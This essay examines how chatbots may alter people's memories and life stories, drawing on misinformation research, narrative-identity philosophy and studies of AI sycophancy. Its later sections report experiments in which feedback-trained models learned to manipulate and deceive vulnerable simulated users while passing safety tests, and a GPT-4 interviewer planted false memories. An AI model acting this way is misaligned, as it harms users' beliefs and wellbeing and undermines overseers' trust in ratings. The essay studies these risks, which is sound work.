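# How conversational AI can distort memory and reframe a person's life story

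## How people remember their lives and turn them into a story

Conversational AI systems (chatbots, or assistants) answer people in ordinary written or spoken language. People now use them to work out what happened in a quarrel, keep a journal, get coaching, and talk through a divorce or a death. When people describe their past to these systems, the replies give them something new to consider about it. Psychologists have known for about fifty years that hearing something about an event can change what a person later reports about it. Research on whether this also holds for chatbots is recent. An even newer worry is that many such changes could add up until an assistant steers how a person understands their life story.

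Autobiographical memory is memory of the events and periods of one's own life. A self-narrative is the story a person tells, to themselves or others, about who they are and how they became that way. Self-narratives draw on autobiographical memory, but two sisters can agree on every event of their childhood and still tell different stories about it. So an assistant could alter someone's story by changing their memory of events, or by changing only how they interpret those events.

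### Memory as reconstruction

Psychologists divide remembering into three stages: encoding, storage and retrieval. In encoding, a person takes in part of what happens, depending on where they look and what they expect to see. Storage keeps some of that over time, and retrieval brings it back to mind. During retrieval, the mind assembles a memory from what survived, general knowledge of how such events usually go, and whatever the person has learned since. The filled-in parts feel no different from the rest. The same process that produces accurate memories can also produce a false memory (a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently, which the person takes to be true).

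In *Empathy-Mediated Narrative Reconstruction of Autobiographical Memory*, Hiraoka, Kumagai and Yamasaki (2026) review the case that people reconstruct memories of their own lives. They write that people select and reorganise memories when recalling them, to fit their present state of mind and the company they are in. They also draw on research into reconsolidation, in which the brain stores a memory again after recalling it. A recalled memory seems to be open to change for a while, though how much depends on its strength, its age and how long the recall lasts. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and they use it to promote their own therapeutic model, which needs better evidence than they give. The broad claim that people reconstruct their memories is old and does not depend on this paper.

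In *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, the philosophers Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) accept that people's present purposes and changing views of themselves affect what they recall. They still hold that there are criteria for telling accurate memories from falsified ones. Without such criteria, it would make no sense to say that a chatbot had distorted a memory.

### The misinformation effect

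The misinformation effect is the change in what people report about an event after they receive false information about it. In the classic demonstration, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) asked about the speed of cars in crashes because people judge speed badly. They cite a test in which Air Force personnel, who knew beforehand that they would have to estimate a car's speed, gave answers ranging from 10 to 50 miles per hour when the car was going 12.

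In their first experiment, 45 students watched seven short film clips of traffic accidents. After each clip, they described the accident and answered some questions, including one about how fast the cars were going when they *hit* each other. Nine students got that wording, and four other groups of nine each got a different verb. The mean estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for *smashed*, 39.3 for *collided*, 38.1 for *bumped*, 34.0 for *hit* and 31.8 for *contacted*. The cars' real speed made much less difference. Some of the crashes were staged at known speeds, and the students gave a slightly higher mean estimate for one at 20 miles per hour (37.7) than for one at 30 (36.2).

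This shows that one word can shift an answer, but not that anybody's memory changed. A student who hesitates between 30 and 40 may simply guess higher because the question used the word *smashed*, an effect psychologists call response bias. Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to test whether the word also changed the memory itself.

This time 150 students saw a film of a four-second, multiple-car accident. Fifty were then asked the speed question with the word *smashed*, fifty were asked it with *hit*, and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, they all answered ten yes-or-no questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none. Sixteen students in the *smashed* group said yes, compared with seven in the *hit* group and six in the group not asked about speed.

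Loftus and Palmer tested whether the verb affected reports of glass only by raising speed estimates, since students who believed the crash was faster might have inferred that glass had broken. They compared students who had given similar speeds. Among those who had said 6 to 10 miles per hour, 27% of the *smashed* group reported glass, compared with 9% of the *hit* group. Averaged over the whole range of speeds, the gap was about 12 percentage points, down from 18 before accounting for estimated speed, so most of the effect remained. Loftus and Palmer proposed that people take in information during an event and afterwards, and that the two merge over time until nobody can tell which detail came from where and "all we have is one 'memory.'"

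The effect is smaller than its fame suggests. Two-thirds of the *smashed* group correctly said there was no glass, and 12% of the students who weren't asked about speed reported glass that was not there. The second experiment also doesn't fully rule out response bias, because a student who remembers the word *smashed* can infer that there was glass without picturing it, and would tick the same box as one who remembers seeing it. This is why the definition above refers to what people *report*. But researchers still use the basic design, in which people see an event, get a misleading question and later take a test. Loftus has since worked with researchers at MIT on versions in which a chatbot asks the questions, as Flam reported in *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*.

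### Knowing where a memory came from

Source monitoring means judging where a remembered detail came from, such as whether the glass came from the film or from the question. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the examples of judging whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it, and whether one saw the defendant holding a knife or heard about the knife later. Lindsay (1994), in *Memory Source Monitoring and Eyewitness Testimony*, applied the idea to witnesses in court, who have to separate what they experienced of the event from everything else they have learned about it.

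A memory does not include a record of its source, so people mostly judge the source by how the memory feels. A detail that is vivid, specific and plausible seems like something they saw. This usually works, but it fails when someone has pictured a suggestion so clearly that it is as vivid as a memory of a real event.

People can misremember where an idea came from as well as physical details. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) uses one framework to explain both eyewitness error and cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes an idea they once encountered for a new one of their own. After an hour with a chatbot, a person can make both errors by confusing what they typed, what the system wrote back, and what they imagined while reading it. A month later, a sentence like "I have always been the one who holds this family together" may feel like their own conclusion, whether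 the chatbot suggested it or only repeated it.

### From a film to a life

A film of a crash suits researchers because they can replay it and count the errors in what people remember, but almost nobody has a film of their own twelfth birthday. Autobiographical memories also reach back decades, have usually been retold many times, and matter more to the person than a stranger's car accident. It is hard to predict whether these differences make them easier or harder to distort. A memory that someone has gone over with relatives and old photographs may be harder to change than a memory of a four-second film, but there is often no way to check a suggestion about it. Researchers have planted false memories of childhood events, most famously of being lost in a shopping mall, so personal importance offers partial protection at best.

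People build up memories of their own lives by telling them to somebody who responds. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) points out that when we talk about our day, our account is often unfinished. The listener takes up one part and ignores another, agrees or objects, and this shapes the account we settle on. That influence has benefits and risks, but having no listener is also bad. A person whose stories nobody takes up can lose their sense of who they are, which the paper treats as part of what makes loneliness so distressing. A chatbot can partly fill the listener's place, and when it does, it probably has some of a listener's influence.

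### False facts and changed meanings

A man who loses his job at forty may later describe it as the push he needed if the next ten years go well, or as the point where everything went wrong if they go badly. The facts of the dismissal are the same in both versions. The philosopher Camp, in *Stories and Selves*, gives the general principle that an event in a story gets its meaning from what it contributes to the ending.

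Reframing is changing the meaning or emotional weight of an experience without necessarily changing the facts remembered. It differs from planting a false memory and is much harder to call an error. Although the letter can prove the man wrong about the date, no document can prove that losing the job wasn't a blessing. Reframing is also a large part of what good friends and good therapists do, so evidence that a chatbot changed what an experience means to someone is not enough to show harm.

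But facts and meanings do affect each other. *Smashed* is a strong description of two cars colliding, though hardly a false one, and a week later some of the students who had read it reported broken glass that wasn't in the film. Loftus and Palmer compared the verb to a label, and cited earlier work in which people who redrew a shape from memory made it look more like the thing it had been named after. A person who accepts a harsher word for an old experience might similarly begin to recall harsher details.

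### Narrative identity

Narrative identity is psychologists' term for the story that ties a person's life together. Dunlop (2021) defines it as a partly psychological, partly social construction that integrates the self and its experience in a broad story. Dan McAdams of Northwestern University, who did the most to develop the idea, told the magazine Nautilus that "the story metaphor fits lives". In his account, people start composing this story in mid-adolescence and keep revising it through adult life, sometimes rewriting it from scratch. He sees it as one part of personality, alongside stable traits and the goals and habits by which people adapt to their circumstances.

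Researchers who study life stories collect people's accounts of important scenes in their lives and code them for recurring patterns, such as redemption sequences, in which something bad leads to something good, and contamination sequences, in which something good is spoiled. McAdams and his co-workers found that people who told more contamination sequences tended to be more depressed and have lower self-esteem. This is a correlation, and low mood may well produce gloomy stories rather than the reverse. But it is a reason to care whether conversational AI nudges people's accounts towards one pattern or the other.

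People can get their own life stories wrong without AI. Nautilus cites the memoirist Frey, who admitted on *Oprah* that he had embellished or invented parts of his book. He later explained that he had written about a person he had created in his mind to help him cope.

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people use computers, counts 30 papers that treat the self as narrative identity. One of its examples is an application essay in which AI connects the applicant's past experiences into a career story that the applicant does not recognise.

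### Schechtman's two constraints

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a person's story makes them who they are. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman begins with two people who ask "Who am I?" An amnesia victim wants to know which person they are, while a confused adolescent already knows that and wants to know what kind of person they are and what they care about. Schechtman thinks philosophers have neglected the adolescent's question. Her narrative self-constitution view is that traits, actions and experiences belong to someone's identity because their self-narrative includes them. *Narrative Self-Constitution*, a chapter surveying her view and related ones, repeats her comparison with cooking, in which the same event plays a different part in different lives, just as an ingredient takes flavour from the dish it goes into.

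Schechtman denies that people can make themselves into anything just by saying so. In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, she grants that self-narratives are notoriously unreliable and says that a theory on which nobody could deceive themselves would be in serious trouble. She therefore places two constraints on which narratives can constitute an identity.

The articulation constraint requires people to be able to explain, when the occasion arises, why they feel or act as they do, in a way that makes sense to themselves and to others. They need not recite their life story. The reality constraint requires the narrative to fit basic facts about the world. Schechtman defends it on practical grounds, because people who get such facts wrong no longer share a world with those around them and cannot live a person's life among them. She means gross errors that persist after correction,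 such as believing that one is immortal. She allows small memory errors that a person would correct once told of them. She also allows differences of interpretation, such as a generally optimistic outlook, and regards them as part of narrating a life.

Mackenzie and Poltera find both constraints too strict. Schechtman gives the example of a man whose behaviour towards his brother reveals a hostility he is unaware of. For Schechtman, the hostility is less a part of him because he cannot articulate it. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that it may be central to who he is, even though he lacks autonomy with respect to it. Plantikow (2020), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident, when deciding what counts as an intelligible account of it takes a good deal of interpretation.

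Galen Strawson denies both that all normal people experience their lives as a story and that they need to in order to live well. He offers himself as a counterexample, saying he has no sense of his own life as a narrative. *The unstoried life* (2018) makes a similar case against self-authorship as an ideal and names both McAdams and Schechtman. The usual reply is that critics expect too much of a self-narrative, which does not have to read like a novel. That is fair, but it probably does not cover everyone. If some people have little self-narrative, an assistant has little to take over, though it could still give them a false memory.

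### The birthday dinner

A woman tells a chatbot that her brother left their father's birthday dinner before the cake, saying he was tired. He apologised by message the next morning, but she is still annoyed and wants to talk about it. The conversation could go wrong in three ways.

A chatbot might ask a woman how she felt when her father slammed the door, when in fact he closed it quietly and she never said he slammed it. Some weeks later, she remembers the slam. Of Schechtman's two constraints, this could break only the reality constraint. If her father tells her the door closed quietly and she corrects herself, the error is of the minor kind that Schechtman allows. She seriously breaks the constraint only if she keeps insisting on the slam when everyone else who was in the room disagrees. The memory meets the articulation constraint because a slammed door makes her anger easier to explain.

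The assistant makes an *omission* when it summarises the conversation and saves the summary as a stored memory, a note about the user that it uses in later conversations. The summary includes the early exit and her annoyance but not the apology. Every sentence in it is true, and Schechtman does not require a self-narrative to include everything, so at first the gap breaks neither constraint. It breaks the reality constraint if, after enough conversations that start from the summary, she comes to believe that he never apologised. It can also damage articulation. If she forgave him because he apologised, and the apology has dropped out of her story, she can no longer explain why she forgave him.

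The chatbot reframes the evening as part of a pattern, suggesting that her brother has been abandoning her all her life. She had not thought of it that way before, but now she does, and she begins to interpret other evenings the same way. She still remembers the quiet door, the tiredness and the message correctly, and she can explain her feelings more fluently than before. The reframing may therefore break neither constraint.

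"Lifelong abandonment" has some factual content. If the brother drove her to hospital last year and rings every Sunday, a father or a friend could argue that the claim departs from reality. But she could answer that he has always called out of duty and without feeling, and Plantikow's objection applies here because no plain fact settles the matter. The chatbot may also be right. Like the man with the hidden hostility, she may have felt abandoned for years without being able to say so, in which case the conversation made her account of herself more accurate. Schechtman's constraints can't separate that case from one in which the chatbot supplied the idea and she adopted it, because both concern what the story is like now, not how she came by it.

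### Self-narrative capture

Self-narrative capture, the worst version of this worry, is the condition in which an assistant's influence, rather than the person's own evidence and reflection, comes to determine the content or meaning of their self-narrative without their noticing or endorsing it. It is a hypothesis, not a diagnosis or an established psychological condition. The term seems to be new, though an obscure earlier use may exist. A web search finds the words close together mainly because personality psychologists such as Dunlop speak of "capturing" a life story when they mean measuring it.

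The idea itself is less new. Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* describes a hypothetical system that gives someone a portrait of themselves more consistent than their own memory, until they begin to feel they don't need to work out the meaning of their life on their own. This is an argument about what might happen, without data to support it.

To find out whether capture occurs, one has to be able to tell it from ordinary influence. Three tests do this, and a case has to pass all of them:

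1. The story changed. What the person says about themselves afterwards differs from what they said before, by more than the usual drift between one telling and the next.
2. The assistant caused the change. The person would not have got there anyway, through a talk with a friend or a bad month.
3. The person neither noticed how the change came about nor would endorse it on finding out.

The third test borrows from the philosopher John Christman, whose view of autonomy Mackenzie and Poltera discuss. For Christman, a belief or value is a person's own if they would not reject it or feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to hold it. In the birthday dinner case, the test is to show the woman the transcript. It is capture if she sees that the chatbot introduced the idea of abandonment in its fourth reply and says she would never have accepted it had she known where it came from.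 If she says instead that she had been close to the thought for years and is glad to have words for it, the chatbot only influenced her. The same is true if she had asked for the harshest reading of her brother, knew she was getting one, and kept it.

Each test needs different evidence. The first needs a record of the story from before the conversations, which people seldom have. The second needs a comparison, ideally with similar people who talked to a human or to no one. The third is the hardest to apply, because the woman has to judge the transcript from her current view of herself. If she has come to see herself as someone her family always leaves, she may simply find the fourth reply perceptive. Mackenzie and Poltera add a condition that helps a little: an autonomous person must also be able to revise what they repudiate. So one can ask whether she can still tell the old story of the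 evening, in which her tired brother went home before the cake and apologized in the morning.

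## Theoretical arguments that an assistant could take over a self-narrative

Philosophers have done much of the thinking about how an assistant could take over a person's self-narrative. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), by Lucy Osler of the University of Exeter, describes one route in detail. A person and a chatbot build false beliefs, memories and self-narratives together over many exchanges, which Osler calls hallucinating *with* AI. People usually say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces false information, such as an invented court case. Osler thinks this is too simple, because it treats the chatbot as making the error alone and the user as just believing it. She acknowledges that she uses the word loosely, and says that anyone who dislikes it can read the paper as being about delusions.

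### Remembering with a notebook

Osler relies on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking and remembering can take place across a person and the objects and people they depend on. In the best-known example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Inga wants to visit a museum in New York and remembers where it is. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his memory.

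Osler treats this as a matter of degree. She borrows criteria from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, including how easily someone can access an aid, how long they have relied on it, how much they trust it, how personal it is, and how much it changes what they can do. A metro map used on a weekend trip scores low, while Otto's notebook scores high, as can a chatbot that saves notes about its user.

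Osler imagines "LLM-Otto", who asks his chatbot for his favourite places in New York. The list includes a Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which doesn't exist, and Otto searches Manhattan for it. If the chatbot also shows him a generated picture of himself at the museum, he may come to remember a visit. Osler thinks Otto's remembering itself went wrong, rather than that he simply believed a false statement, because the chatbot is part of how he remembers.

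The error can also come from a business decision. In an example Osler takes from Robert Clowes, Otto keeps his list in an app, and the company changes the free version to show popular tourist spots. Otto keeps visiting the places it shows, believing they are his own favourites.

The theory of distributed cognition is controversial, but Osler says her main worries don't depend on it. That seems right, because Otto's trouble comes from relying on something he has stopped checking, which is just as serious if his memory is entirely inside his skull.

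### A notebook that answers

In Osler's account, chatbots differ from Otto's notebook because they have two functions. They both store and retrieve information and act as a "quasi-Other", something people treat as a conversation partner even when they know nobody is there. She thinks the combination is persuasive because the fluent, well-informed answers look objective, while the friendly replies feel like agreement from another person, for example that the user was right to be angry.

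People check what is real by seeing whether others agree. When Osler hears a ringing, she asks her partner whether the sound is in the room or her tinnitus is getting worse. Similarly, after a quarrel, people ask a friend whether the other person really was being rude.

A chatbot has not witnessed the events a user describes. Osler gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to get hold of a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude takes the inheritance as given and suggests talking to her mother, looking into Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. Someone who supplies all the premises can mistake the reply for independent support. By choosing what to disclose, Osler writes, people can unwittingly train a chatbot to confirm that they were the wronged partner in a break-up or the rational one in a family argument.

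The person and the chatbot build the account together in small steps. The person gives a slightly slanted account, the chatbot accepts it and adds to it, and the person takes the addition as confirmation and returns with more. Osler's main case is a man with psychosis whose companion chatbot affirmed his belief that he was an assassin. The case shows how far affirmation can go, but it is little evidence of how often this happens to people who are well.

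Osler's related chapter, *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025), distinguishes two opposite dangers. One is narrative deference, Eleanor Byrne's term for letting someone else take authority over the story of an experience that is central to one's life. People may defer to a chatbot because it seems impartial and seems to have read everything. The other danger is that the user has too much control and gets back whatever flattering story they put in.

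Only the first case is clearly capture. A man who coaxes a chatbot into calling him a misunderstood genius is mostly deceiving himself, although the chatbot helps. His case passes the second test of capture, that the assistant caused the change, only if he would have dropped the idea had the chatbot not agreed. He might have, because a flattering story is hard to keep up when nobody else believes it.

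An external record can also protect a self-narrative. Osler cites Anna Bortolan's argument that someone in a depressive episode may be unable to remember being any other way, and that digital records can help them hold on to a fuller sense of who they are. A mood diary might show them that earlier episodes passed within weeks. Osler also describes the reverse case, in which a person was depressed for years and their diaries make it harder to begin a story about being happy, so even an accurate record could hold someone back.

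### From notes to a life story

A chatbot that forgot everything at the end of each conversation could slant one evening's account but would have trouble organising a whole life story. In an essay for Pursuit, Grant Blashki, a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes two technical changes that removed that limit. First, early language models could take in about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), while current systems can take in one or two million, enough for months of conversation. Second, many systems now save notes between conversations. Blashki argues that such systems can select and organise what someone has told them, and so could produce the unusually consistent portrait he warns about.

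He offers himself as an example. ChatGPT summarized his year from 909 conversations and picked out three themes without being asked. He found the summary accurate, but it bothered him that he had accepted it without question. This is one man's reaction to a summary that seems to have been right, but it shows how little effort it takes to accept one. He would presumably have reacted in much the same way if the summary had been slightly wrong.

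The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* combines Osler's argument with Heersmink's work on identity. It argues that people build their life stories by condensing experience, often with the help of diaries and photographs, so a flawed aid makes the identity itself unstable. This claim is too strong, since most people who lose a diary or a phone full of photographs still know who they are. An aid that replies and suggests interpretations might matter more, but the comparison with diaries can't establish that.

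### The retelling loop

These arguments fit together as a loop. It is easiest to follow with the woman whose brother left the birthday dinner early:

1. She recounts the evening. She already selects, perhaps dwelling on the empty chair and mentioning his apology last.
2. The assistant rewords and selects. "He went home early" comes back as "he walked out", and the apology gets no mention.
3. She accepts this version or edits it. Correcting it takes effort, and "walked out" suits her mood.
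4. The system stores a version, in this case a note that her brother walked out of a family dinner.
5. The stored version shapes the next telling. At Christmas she complains that he arrived late, the assistant brings up the dinner, and she now describes Christmas as the second time he let the family down.

The first step needs no testing, since people plainly do tell chatbots about their lives. Loftus and Palmer's experiments, which compared the words *smashed* and *hit* in questions about a film, indirectly support the second step, though they didn't involve a chatbot. Versions with a chatbot as the questioner bear on the second and third steps together. Osler and Blashki argue for these steps without testing them.

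The fourth has observational support. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a study of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users, found that the system had created 96% of them unilaterally. So the woman probably did not ask for the note about her brother. But the figure only measures who initiated the saving, and a note that nobody requested can still be accurate.

The fifth step is that stored notes affect later replies, and that those replies change how a person tells their story. The first part is true by design. The second is an empirical question, on which Osler and Blashki offer argument and anecdote. In a conference abstract on sharing stories with ChatGPT, *No, I don't think you mentioned that before*, Georgapoulou (2025) called the joint construction of personal stories by users and AI an obvious gap in the research.

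Psychiatrists have proposed a similar loop for delusions. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, describe an "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, produces highly personalised content and validates ideas without testing them against reality. They say that researchers have observed each feature separately. They hypothesise that the three combine to produce delusions, and offer this hypothesis as a guide for research.

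Even if every step in the loop occurs, the grievance need not grow without limit. Suppose each round adds one point of grievance to the woman's story, and a talk with her father afterwards removes half of the total. The grievance is then never more than one point after each talk, however many rounds she goes through. If the talk removes only a tenth, the grievance climbs towards nine points. If she talks to nobody else, it keeps growing. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how the same assistant could be nearly harmless to one person and a serious problem for another, depending on who else hears the story.

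### When the assistant changes the judge

If an assistant can take over the self-narrative of its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, it can also change how that person answers when asked whether it serves them. This is a problem for a company that wants to build an assistant that serves its principal, because asking that person is the obvious way to check.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a score. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is one with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents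 what the person wants, and it never changes.

Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function change by using a separate one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions, so it can include a self-narrative. An action can change both the world and θ, and the same action can score well under one θ and badly under another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

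In their simplest example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the system loses 100 points on the first step and regains them on the second, so over three or more steps it scores highest by turning Bob into someone he did not want to be.

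The same thing can happen to a self-narrative. Say the assistant can respond to the woman's account of the dinner in two ways. With neutral questioning, it asks what else happened that evening, and she keeps her original outlook. With a grievance reframing, it suggests lifelong abandonment, and her outlook changes. Invented scores out of ten show how she would rate each conversation from each outlook:

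| | Original outlook | Altered outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questioning | 6 | 4 |
| Grievance reframing | 3 | 9 |

If she rates the conversation afterwards, from whatever outlook it left her with, she gives neutral questioning 6 and the reframing 9. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings would teach it to reframe. If she judges both conversations from the altered outlook, the reframing still scores higher, 9 to 4. If she judges both from her original outlook, neutral questioning scores higher, 6 to 3, and the reframing is forbidden.

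Scoring each session by the outlook she brings to it leads back to Bob. The first reframing session scores 3 and every later one scores 9, while neutral sessions always score 6. Both approaches have 12 points after two sessions, and reframing leads by 21 to 18 after three.

The earlier self should not always decide, because the same table also describes good therapy. Suppose she grew up believing she had caused her father's drinking. She gives 6 to a therapist who asks neutral questions and leaves the belief alone, because the sessions are comfortable. She gives 3 to one who challenges it, because she feels that he is excusing her. A year later she no longer blames herself, gives the challenge 9, and thinks the comfortable sessions were largely a waste of time. If the earlier self decides, she never gets this help. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that the influence on Bob can look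 desirable if the same numbers come with a different story. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

The earlier self can even choose changes it would regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that follows his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

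Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose ratings count. One uses the person's final state. They think this is close to how companies usually train chatbots, which is by asking people to compare answers after reading them. Another uses the states the person would have passed through without the AI. A more cautious rule allows a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. If neutral questioning stands in for doing nothing in the table, the cautious rule blocks the grievance reframing, because with her original outlook she would rate it 3 and neutral questioning 6. It blocks the therapist for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

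Limiting the system to planning for one session doesn't solve this either. It removes any reason to sacrifice points now for gains in later sessions, but the system can still gain from reframing if she gives her rating at the end of the session, after the reframing has worked.

The model is mathematical, uses toy examples, and assumes that designers already know how each version of a person would rate everything. In practice they would have to guess, which makes the problem harder. The model does show that ratings alone cannot distinguish capture from good therapy, because both can produce identical ratings. Telling them apart requires other information, such as whether the new story is true or whether the woman could see how she came to hold it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about being changed in a particular way. Showing the woman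 the transcript is a rough attempt to find out how she feels about the way she was changed.

### Training on users' approval

Carroll and colleagues showed that an incentive to influence people can exist. Later in 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues) tested whether training would make a language model act on such an incentive. The team used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The team trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

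One of their four settings imitated therapy. A simulated user described a problem, such as being tempted by drugs, and rated a single reply. The team generated 76,800 opening situations for this setting. In the first version, every user liked being encouraged. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence, and sometimes gave advice on how to do it.

Not all real users are like that, so the team then divided the simulated users into two groups. One group's background details implied that the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other group's details suggested independence, and these users did not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An inspector who sampled a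 few dozen conversations could easily miss this behaviour.

The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The team tried mixing safety examples into the training, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the safety scores. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the team let the trained models write out their reasoning, some of it looked strategic, but far more of it simply justified whatever the training had rewarded. An assistant may therefore be able to take over someone's story without anything like a plan.

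The therapy setting falls short of self-narrative capture because its users already wanted to do the harmful thing and the conversation ended after one reply. The model learned to indulge their wishes but had no chance to change how they saw themselves. Another setting comes closer to what the table above describes. Its users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, and those who did it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and no humans took part in any of the simulations.

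These experiments are now dated, since the model was small even then and companies have since changed their training methods. Users' approval still influences commercial assistants, and not only through training. When OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained, and the company said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier", according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*. Users' preferences thus pushed the assistant's design back in a direction OpenAI had just moved away from, although warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, and responding to complaints isn't the same as training a model to manipulate people.

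### Other people have always done this

Families, friends and therapists also help shape people's life stories, often badly. Osler herself describes relatives who keep bringing up a grown woman's childhood mistakes, making it hard for her to see herself as mature, and partners who quietly discourage any story in which she is capable or independent. People don't usually call this kind of influence self-narrative capture. If a chatbot's suggestions are no worse than a relative's, it seems arbitrary to single them out, and they may be a great improvement for someone with a cruel family.

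This objection defeats any argument that treats joint authorship as harmful in itself. Four replies try to show that an assistant is different.

The argument from scale is the weakest. A single assistant can talk to millions of people and give many of them the same slant, whereas an overbearing relative affects one family. Osler worries that chatbots have absorbed social prejudices from their training text and may nudge people from marginalised groups towards stories that fit the dominant culture. This reach is a good reason for governments and researchers to care about small effects, but it doesn't make the woman's story any less her own. Films and self-help books also supply millions of people with ready-made plots.

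A better reply is that some people prefer to tell a chatbot about embarrassing or very personal experiences, and then no friend or relative hears the story and can object to it. In the made-up numerical example of the retelling loop, the grievance grew without limit only when nobody else was there to correct it. But people also confide in therapists and priests, and many chatbot users talk to their families as well. So the reply holds for someone who talks to an assistant instead of other people, but is much weaker for someone who talks to both.

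Osler also argues, according to Live Science, that most generative AI makes its profits from engagement, so reducing sycophancy would reduce profits. The simulations by Williams and colleagues show how such an incentive could affect an assistant's behaviour without anyone intending it. However, therapists also earn more when clients keep coming back, and relatives can gain a great deal from a story in which they were right. A flat monthly subscription brings in the same amount whether someone talks for ten minutes a day or three hours, although the company needs both users to renew. The incentive is real, but its strength depends on how a company earns its money and what it trains on.

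The strongest reply is that an assistant has no shared past with the person. Osler's sister will confirm that Osler was a bossy older sister, and will question her if she claims to have been a quiet one, because the sister was there. A chatbot has only what the user has told it. Osler says in the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* that such systems lack the experience of the world they would need to know when to push back. She doubts that better fact-checking will fix this, because nobody keeps an electronic record of most of family life and much of what people ask about is interpretation.

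A therapist didn't witness the events either, so the assistant's absence from them cannot be the whole difference between the two. The assistant's stored memory also creates the appearance of a shared past. When it says at Christmas that this sounds like the birthday dinner, it seems to be remembering the dinner with her, but it is only returning an edited copy of what she said. A therapist's notes have the same limits, but a therapist can know that and ask what her brother would say. A developer could design an assistant to ask this too, and to label its notes as her account of the evening. Even then, if she later wonders whether her brother ever apologised, her father may remember hearing about the message, while the assistant can search only what she told it, including its note that her brother walked out.

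## Experiments on AI and memory for witnessed events

Since 2024, several teams have rerun the classic misinformation experiments with a chatbot, an AI-written text or an AI-edited picture as the source of the false detail.

### A police chatbot with leading questions

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of a shop robbery. Everyone then played Pac-Man for a few minutes. A control group of 50 took a memory test without any interview. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, though they had come on foot.

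Fifty people answered these questions in an online survey. Another fifty answered a scripted chatbot that asked the same questions one after another. The last fifty talked to a generative chatbot, running on GPT-4, that also commented on each answer. Both chatbot groups believed they were talking to an AI police interviewer.

The chatbot's comments are the important part of the design. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to treat the false answer to a misleading question as correct, calling it consistent with the evidence and often adding detail. So a person who said yes to the camera question was told that they were right and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and was praised for their attention to detail. Another person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, and in fact none did. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records and that only a small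 percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. In the test afterwards, that person reported having seen a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, which fits the camera exchange but not the tattoo exchange, where the chatbot contradicted a user who was right. The generative group received praise, invented evidence and social pressure together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

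The memory test had 25 questions, with answers on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Any answer on the yes side of the midpoint to one of the five critical questions counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 people took the test again. The table gives the average number of false memories per person, out of five:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
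| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

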